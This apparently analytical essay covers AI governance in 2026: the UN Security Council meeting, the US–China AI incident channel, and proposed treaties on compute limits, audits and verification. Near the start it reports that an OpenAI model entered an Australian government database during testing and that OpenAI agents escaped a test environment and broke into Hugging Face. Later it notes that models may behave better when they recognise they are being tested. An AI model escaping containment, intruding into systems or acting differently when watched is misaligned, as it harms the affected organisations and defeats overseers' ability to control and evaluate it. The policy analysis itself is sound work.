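In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government database of health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government did not learn of the intrusion until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

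In July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack. Xiao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had cited the case by 3 September, so officials could have known about it well before that month's meetings. The UN panel's brief on agents, which examined the attack, came out on 21 September.

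Both incidents did little direct damage compared with Chernobyl. They worried governments mainly as a sign of what more capable agents might do. But Australia took about three months to learn that someone else's AI had been inside its system, while the outside world learned of Chernobyl after two days.

### What the experts and companies asked for

The Security Council had discussed AI before the incidents. It first met on the subject in July 2023, when China's representative said the technology should not become a "runaway horse" (The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023)). Four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

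France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting of ministers for 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise that could help make cyber, biological or chemical weapons. Australia's prime minister disclosed the health database intrusion on the day of the meeting.

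Four outside speakers addressed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their proposals.

| Speaker | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting system, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
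| Altman | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about threats |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements that every country could accept, ways to verify commitments, common standards for safety tests, and notification of serious incidents |
| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of the full records of what agents did, and wider use of open-source AI |

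Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). This was the most demanding proposal that day, since a licensing authority could refuse permission. Members of the UN panel are allowed to campaign for policies in their own name, but a government that dislikes licensing may now find it easier to dismiss the panel as political.

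Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). He proposed that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can keep it safe and under control. But this test means little until someone decides what counts as strong evidence, and under the Seoul commitments each company decides that for itself.

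Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would give up very little by accepting it, because a 1972 treaty already bans the weapons themselves. But that treaty has no inspection system, so the verification Amodei also proposed would be harder to negotiate than the ban and probably more valuable.

The speakers disagreed on some points. Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was the target of the July attack, thought the greatest danger was an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Delangue also warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. The companies' commercial interests differ, since Hugging Face depends on open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI could gain from standards that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. All four speakers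 still wanted better disclosure of incidents, including the three whose companies would have to do some of the disclosing.

### "Global governance"

Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected the idea that rapid progress was a reason to pause, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

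The United States held the same position before the incidents. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. On 25 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments at the Pax Silica summit to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction (Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

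CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the objection to the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to the plan, many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas that conflict with American values, and China's Communist Party has growing influence over them. The administration would rather set standards by selling American technology, since countries that build on American chips and models tend to adopt American ways of using them.

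There is a clear strategic reason for this position. The United States has most of the world's computing power for AI, so it would lose the most from global limits. It also has few allies on the subject at the UN, as the vote on the scientific panel showed, whereas other countries can't outvote it in talks with China alone.

China wants the UN to have the main role. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council to give equal weight to development and safety. 吴 and 冯 (2026) reported in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* that five days later, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that China wants a fair global system built around the UN. This position helps China because many developing countries share its interest in access to AI and its dislike of American dominance. But supporting UN governance in general does not commit China to limits on its own developers.

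The other permanent members of the Council were also divided. France wanted common rules under the UN with stronger safeguards, and Britain's foreign secretary called for transparency from AI companies and better protection against accidents. Russia's representative agreed that people must control AI but thought each state should set its own controls. Any of the five permanent members can veto a binding Council decision, and the United States and Russia both opposed international controls, so the Council was very unlikely to order anyone to reduce the danger.

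### The coalition of 21 countries

Just before the meeting, 21 countries from Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems. The Netherlands was among them, but the United States and China were not, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026).

Most countries have few or no frontier developers, so they give up little by calling for oversight, but their calls can still be sincere. Australia's experience gives other countries a good reason to want oversight, since an American company's test can harm a government that has no authority over the company.

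The coalition could write rules among willing states, as the landmine treaty's supporters did, but nearly all frontier models belong to companies in the two absent countries. The Netherlands has some leverage through ASML's chip-printing machines. Using it to demand safety rules would put the Dutch government in conflict with the United States, its partner in Pax Silica.

Concern about AI extended well beyond this group. Speakers from 128 of the 194 delegations mentioned AI in that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Many were concerned about access and accountability as well as control.

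### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. By September 2026, more than two years after the Geneva talks, the two countries had not held another round, which Xiao found remarkable given how fast the technology had moved.

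President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss, probably within four to eight weeks, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals (Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*).

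The idea of a special channel for incidents also circulated early. Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had published a proposal for one by 11 July. They cite Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities to which Anthropic limited access, and do not mention the attack on Hugging Face. In their view, Mythos seems to have made the Trump administration take frontier risks more seriously, and it also worried Chinese experts.

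Chinese and US teams discussed AI again during economic and trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent concentrated on the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

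Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, the day after the Security Council meeting, and their governments published the results two days later. Trump did not seem to want much more than an alert channel. Gold (2026) reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that he would leave AI "exactly where it is".

### What each government promised

Each government published its own account of the agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese account.

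| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Duty to send a warning | None stated | None stated |

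The two accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems far more capable than people, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese government kept using the old one. The difference is probably harmless unless an official argues that the channel covers only super intelligence, and so doesn't apply to an accident with an ordinary model.

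According to these accounts, the governments have to hold talks and set up a channel but don't have to use it. This makes the agreement more like the 1963 hotline than the Chernobyl convention, which requires reporting.

China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). This could matter for AI because soldiers may well be the ones who have to judge whether a cyberattack is deliberate.

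Two days after the announcement, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was giving up its broad approach to governance for America's narrower one, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The spokesman said China still saw the UN as the main channel and was also willing to talk with the United States. These positions are compatible, because China and its main rival can share a private line even though China wants global rules made through the UN and the United States rejects them.

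### Chip controls and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out the American expectations for the dialogue on 10 November. He said in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. China's public summary did not list those subjects.

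On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific countries.

In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, because they would damage the trust that technical cooperation needs. The new controls did not stop the leaders from meeting, but they may make Chinese experts less willing to discuss their models with a government that is trying to slow their development. Bessent saw no contradiction between the controls and the dialogue. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models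 used in cyberattacks.

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But Bessent was describing a conversation, and both militaries could interpret words such as "major" and "involved" loosely. In Geneva that same week, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

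It is not clear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. In the remarks AsiaOne reported after the trip, Bessent discussed military AI, chips and trade but did not mention a session of the dialogue. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi itself. On that reading, the governments kept their promise by talking about AI in Shenzhen, though a leaders' conversation would be a poor substitute for a session at which technical experts compared their tests.

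### What the channel still lacks

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not said publicly which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Karson and Koh suggest defining an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system fails, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, and which endangers life or property so badly that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. This would keep trivial cases out of the alert channel. It would probably also exclude the Australian intrusion, which had only minor direct effects, and perhaps the attack on Hugging Face. The American proposal to cover threats to national security could have a similar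 result.

A high threshold is reasonable for emergency calls, but small failures are useful evidence about larger ones. Both governments could bring their less serious cases to the regular sessions of the dialogue, much as countries have shared reports of nuclear safety incidents since Three Mile Island. Karson and Koh also want routine exchanges so that the people at each end know how to use the channel before an emergency.

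For staffing, they suggest that the US State Department take the lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes often disrupt military contacts first.

The record strongly supports that concern. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American forces bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for responding to an AI agent spreading through computer networks. China also left that link unused during disputes in 2022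 and 2023.

A channel between two governments also excludes other countries. If an American agent enters an Australian system, the United States can warn China, which has not been harmed, but the agreement does not require the United States to warn Australia. Bengio and Amodei proposed incident reporting among many countries partly for this reason.

The longest delay may come before a warning reaches a country's own government. Australia waited about three months for news of the intrusion, and a fast channel to Beijing would be of little use if the US government heard from its own companies that late. Xiao describes a related problem, the "expertise-authority gap": companies and researchers understand the most advanced systems, while governments have the power to act in a crisis. Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is still weak in both countries, but they would start anyway because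 the channel would take time to set up and the risks are growing quickly. Their argument is good because a basic channel costs so little, provided that governments also require companies to report.

### Why the United States and China agreed

Comparing the dates helps to separate the influence of the incidents from other causes.

| Date | Step | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Security Council holds its first meeting on AI | Before both incidents |
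| May and November 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva and Lima | Before both incidents |
| September 2025 | United States rejects global governance of AI | Before both incidents |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to start an AI dialogue | Before both incidents |
| By 11 July 2026 | Karson and Koh propose an incident channel | After the undisclosed Australian intrusion |
| 19–20 September 2026 | United States proposes an alert system | After both incidents |
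| 23 September 2026 | Security Council discusses frontier AI risks | After both incidents |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on a channel | After both incidents |

The incidents therefore cannot explain why the two governments decided to talk, but they could have influenced the decision to add a channel. The plans announced in May were for a general dialogue and a protocol on non-state actors, but by September the Americans were concentrating on alerts about incidents. The attack on Hugging Face had made it much easier to imagine an accident that would need such an alert. It is hard to say how much this mattered, since researchers had already worked out the idea of an alert channel and the governments might have adopted it anyway.

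If Karson and Koh are right about Mythos, its measured ability to do harm had begun to change official thinking before the July attack. This evidence alarmed experts in both countries, whereas a government can dismiss a single accident as another country's carelessness.

Fear of misreading a cyberattack best explains why the governments chose an alert channel. Xiao describes how an accident could look deliberate, leaving officials little time to find out the truth before they retaliate. Both governments would lose if that happened, and they can reduce the risk without slowing their own AI development. Bessent gave the same purpose for the dialogue in November.

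A warning helps only if the receiving government has some reason to believe it, because an attacker could also call its attack an accident. Suppose China detects an intrusion by an American agent and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that the United States would send a warning after 80% of accidents and a false one to disguise 20% of attacks. If China receives a warning, the chance that it faces an attack drops from 50% to 20%. If it receives none, the chance rises to 80%.

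Silence therefore becomes alarming once a channel works well. Suppose American companies report so few accidents to Washington that it can send a warning after only 30% of all accidents. A warning then lowers the estimated chance that an incident was an attack only to 40%, and silence raises it to just 53%. The channel is much less informative, even though the telephone line works as well as before.

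The clearest American motive in May was the fear that non-state actors would use powerful AI. Xiao considers this the most promising area for early cooperation, since neither government wants terrorists to have such systems. The September statements announced no protocol on the subject. One obstacle may be that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Strict rules against giving powerful models to non-state actors would restrict Chinese companies more than the American companies that keep their models closed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could limit even those.

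Trade diplomacy explains much of the timing. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and the two governments needed something to announce at each one. The May meeting also created two boards, on trade and on investment. In September the leaders extended a trade truce by two months and discussed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years. The US treasury secretary pressed for the AI channel while also dealing with trade. The channel imposed no binding duties, so the governments could easily add it to their announcements.

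This origin made agreement easier, but it also exposes the channel to trade disputes. Karson and Koh note that American officials may fear that China will ask for concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best protection is for both sides to see the risk as roughly equal, so that neither can treat the channel as a favour it could withdraw. The truce and the tariff cuts were left for Trump and Xi to settle in Miami in mid-December, and the rules of the AI channel were still unpublished.

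## Proposed treaties to limit the development of advanced AI

The alert channel between the United States and China may help the two governments handle an accident, but it does not require either to hold back a system that could cause one. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several treaties that would impose this requirement. The four main designs differ in what triggers a limit and how much evidence of danger they need.

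| Proposal | What sets off the limit | Who decides | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty (2025) | Audits above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes | Audits come before harm, but a pause waits for a warning sign |
| Halt on superintelligence (2025) | Any training run above 10²⁴ operations | A council led by the United States and China | Before any warning sign |
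| Certification of countries (2023) | A country's failure to meet safety standards | An international certifying body | Before harm, if the standards require it |
| Red lines (2025) | A forbidden use or behaviour | Governments, under rules they have yet to write | Before harm for uses, mostly after a warning sign for behaviours |

### Computing power as a trigger

Most proposals would regulate AI models whose training takes more than a certain amount of computing power, or compute. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as one multiplication. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. One chip would reach 10²¹ operations in about 12 days, and 12,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ in about three months.

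The proposed limits cover most of that range. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²¹ in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10²³ in one by Tolga Bilge, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. By comparison, the EU's AI Act applies its rules on systemic risk above 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

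Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Models trained with more of it are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, but neither link is guaranteed. The main advantage of compute is that it comes from physical chips, which governments can count. By contrast, the quality of training data has no standard unit, and developers struggle to predict a model's capabilities before training it.

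### A pause that depends on tests

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let AI development continue but require audits of models above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if it found the risk unacceptable.

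The international network of AI institutes already provides part of this system, but China is not a member, and the institutes mostly test models with the developers' consent. The treaty would have to bring China into the network and give the institutes legal power over some of the world's most valuable companies.

The treaty would also depend on tests that are still unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that models will probably become better at noticing when someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in normal use.

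Even with an accurate result, a government may not know what to do. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti to work backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Such a trial would be much more convincing than a quiz, but developers might release a newer model before it finished.

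When the evidence is unclear, a project goes ahead if regulators must prove that the model is dangerous, but stops if, as Miotti and Wasil propose, the developer must prove that it is safe. Negotiators would therefore have to settle the evidence dilemma when they assigned the burden of proof in the treaty, before they knew which models it would affect.

A state would give up little by joining, because its companies could keep working until one failed an audit. The treaty would face its first serious test when a company had to pause. That company's government would have the most reason to dispute the audit result, and a company that hid a training run could gain several months on its competitors.

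### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes much stricter limits. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks developers are not on course to make superintelligent AI safe. The proposed agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers had a record of solving AI control problems over several years.

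The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have stopped both. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and forbids anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

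An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. All members would promise in advance to help with reasonable measures like these, or at least not to obstruct them.

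This resembles the "swift, and sure punishment" of the Baruch Plan and has a similar weakness. The council could put great pressure on a small country. But if the United States or China broke the rules, only the other would be strong enough to punish it, and doing so would risk war.

A government's incentive to cheat on the treaty depends on what it believes about superintelligence. If it expects superintelligence to kill everyone, it has no reason to build it secretly. It is then in an assurance game, where each side prefers to comply as long as the others do. If it expects to control the technology, it could hope to gain a permanent military lead by cheating. The treaty would be fairly stable between two governments that both expected catastrophe, but would need very strict inspection if either expected to keep control.

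Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt. Experts disagree about whether the risk is that high. The draft cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. A smaller chance could still justify a halt because the damage would be so great, but the case would then depend more on the halt's downsides.

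Other states might join for security, for access to AI infrastructure or to avoid sanctions. But the institute accepts that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. It therefore suggests proceeding in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The alert channel agreed in September 2026 could serve as one such measure, although neither government has described it as a step towards limits.

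### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed a treaty enforced through trade restrictions. A new international organisation would certify countries whose own regulators enforced minimum standards for AI, but would not inspect individual companies. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those countries.

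Each government would supervise its own developers, so the organisation would depend much less on foreign inspectors entering laboratories. In aviation, an international agency similarly audits national safety regulators. A country that certified its companies too easily could attract investment while still trading freely, so the audits would have to be strict.

Countries would have a clear reason to join, as they did with the ozone treaty, whose members restricted trade with outsiders. The chip ban is more practical than the import ban because few companies make advanced chips. Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban, since a car designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other. The threat would also be weak against the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because a group of medium-sized economies could hardly stop trading with either.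 At least one of the two would therefore probably have to join early.

The standards would determine whether this system acted before harm occurred. Trager and colleagues suggest a compute threshold of 10²⁴ operations, according to Scholefield and colleagues. States could begin with rules they already agreed on and tighten them as evidence improved, which suits a subject where knowledge changes quickly. This approach also means that a country could be fully certified under rules too weak to prevent a disaster.

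### Red lines

In September 2025, during the annual meeting of world leaders at the UN, more than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot switch off. As of December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement.

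The examples need different kinds of rules. Governments can ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons before anyone tries it, and Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use these weapons. A ban on systems that copy themselves is harder to apply, because a developer may not know that a model can do so until a test or an accident reveals it. The red line would then serve as a signal to stop, and would prevent harm only if the developer did so in time.

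Red lines appeal to governments because many of them forbid things governments do not intend to do. For the same reason, a list of them might change little. A state could respond faster in a crisis if it secretly automated part of its nuclear command, and no government would let foreign inspectors examine that system to check. The call for red lines leaves negotiators to decide who would judge violations and what the consequences would be.

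A month later, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a broader appeal to ban the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely, and strong public support. This is a single red line, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presents its draft as one way to put such a ban into practice.

### An atomic agency or a joint laboratory

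In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful projects and test whether they met safety standards. The halt and the conditional treaty would both need a body to do this, so an agency is better understood as part of a treaty than as an alternative to one.

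Some proposals include a joint international laboratory. Under Bilge's proposal, only the laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ operations, and even it could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would give an international consortium sole control over training above 10²⁴ operations. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base the laboratory's role on risk instead of compute. Under their proposal, no one could build systems with an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safeguards existed.

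The idea of a shared international laboratory goes back to 1946, when American consultants proposed that one international authority do all nuclear work with military uses. Members of such a laboratory would have a reason to stop racing, because they would all benefit from the results. But their scientists could take what they learned home, and the laboratory would be an obvious target for spies. Scher and colleagues think that nobody, even at an international laboratory, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. They would consider a globally monitored project only as one of the conditions for ending their proposed halt.

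Any new organisation would face less favourable political conditions than the International Atomic Energy Agency did in the 1950s. The Institute for Law & AI points out that states now often prefer to adapt existing institutions, and that US policy has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

### How inspectors would check

The first task is to find the computers. Twelve thousand H100s need roughly 17 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, so investigators could look for a site that uses that much power in satellite images, power records and construction contracts, as intelligence agencies can already do.

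Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and enforcing the strictest treaties would require finding them. A training run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 390 H100s if it lasts a month. At 2025 prices, these would cost about $12 million and use about as much electricity as 400 American homes. They could fit inside an ordinary commercial building, which would not stand out in satellite images.

Inspectors would therefore also have to track the chips. New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them that a register could record each one's path from the factory to its owner. Pax Silica members plan to test a system for verifying where chips come from, which could supply some of these records, although its purpose is to secure supplies. Chips already sold are harder to track. To find them, Scher and colleagues propose combining compulsory reporting, intelligence work, rewards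 for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because each power would assume the other was hiding some chips.

Once inspectors knew where the chips were, they would have to find out what the chips were being used for, because running a finished model for customers can be legal while training a new one is not. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the machines. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, suggested in 2023 that developers could save records as they trained a model, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the calculation and compare the results. If 1% of the recorded segments were false and inspectors repeated 300 random segments, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. This method cannot reveal work on chips that inspectors don't know about, so they would have to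 count the chips first.

A 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues cite, describes six largely independent ways to check large AI projects. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Governments could already use the methods that rely on people, though a whistleblower in an authoritarian state would take a serious risk. Many of the technical devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined attempt to defeat them. Remote checks are also at an early stage, and an owner could avoid some of them by refusing a software update.

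A ban on research would require checks on people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them and look for unapproved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the draft treaty allows. These checks are probably the least reliable part of the plan, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

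Outside experts already do some checking inside companies. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Anthropic was cooperating with an organisation from its own country, and a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory, or an American inspector in a Chinese one, would meet far more resistance.

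Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several independent organisations to work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how the company divided its compute. A treaty could make arrangements like this compulsory and give other governments a way to trust the findings.

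### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If a treaty fixed its limit at 10²⁴ operations and nothing else changed, after one year developers could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations when the limit was set. After two years, that figure would be 9 × 10²⁴.

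| Years after signing | Operations a legal run at 10²⁴ would have needed at signing | Operations now needed for what took 10²⁴ at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

After a little over four years, a developer could use fewer than 10²² operations, which the draft would not monitor, to match the strongest model that was legal at signing. The limit on unregistered chips would weaken too. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to complete 10²⁴ operations. Five years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about three days.

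Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. Another discovery of that size would leave inspectors little time to adjust.

Negotiators could lower the threshold regularly. Miotti and Wasil propose a yearly meeting for this, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review as often as every couple of months. But each reduction would bring smaller groups of chips under inspection, and eventually inspectors would have to check consumers' computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for proposing to restrict research as well as compute.

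Recent figures show that high thresholds already miss important models. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. The reporting rule in Biden's executive order would not have covered them, though a limit of 10²⁴ might well have.

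Scher and colleagues, who drafted the proposed halt, warned in 2025 that once AI could do much of the work of developing AI, a treaty would have to control how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones. Anthropic now says that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. An agreement that covered only training might have been enough in 2025, but it would give less protection today.

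### Objections and replies

Critics of a halt expect secret projects. Scher and colleagues answer that large hidden facilities probably did not exist in 2025, and that hiding the chips, electricity and staff all at once would be hard. This is persuasive for projects with tens of thousands of chips but much less so for those with a few hundred, which better algorithms keep making more useful. Delaying a halt also makes cheating easier, because every year adds more chips to find and gives governments longer to build secret sites.

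A limit could also freeze the lead of whoever was ahead. Under the draft halt, a country could keep using models it had trained before the ban, while latecomers could not train anything as good. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the American atomic monopoly in 1946. American officials might instead object that the United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit it would. Access to shared infrastructure could soften the latecomers' complaint. The American objection has no easy answer, though a lead is worth little if the race ends in catastrophe.

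The power to monitor chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, and a council of two states would have enormous influence over everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and joint control between countries. Their comparison holds only if superintelligence is fairly close and someone can control it. If it is many decades away, the treaty would impose surveillance now for a benefit that might never come.

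A long halt would also delay useful technology. The draft exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but general models help researchers in many fields at once, and a halt would prevent better ones. Scher and colleagues accept this delay. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve the technical problems. They would prepare for a long halt because governments can shorten it if the work goes well.

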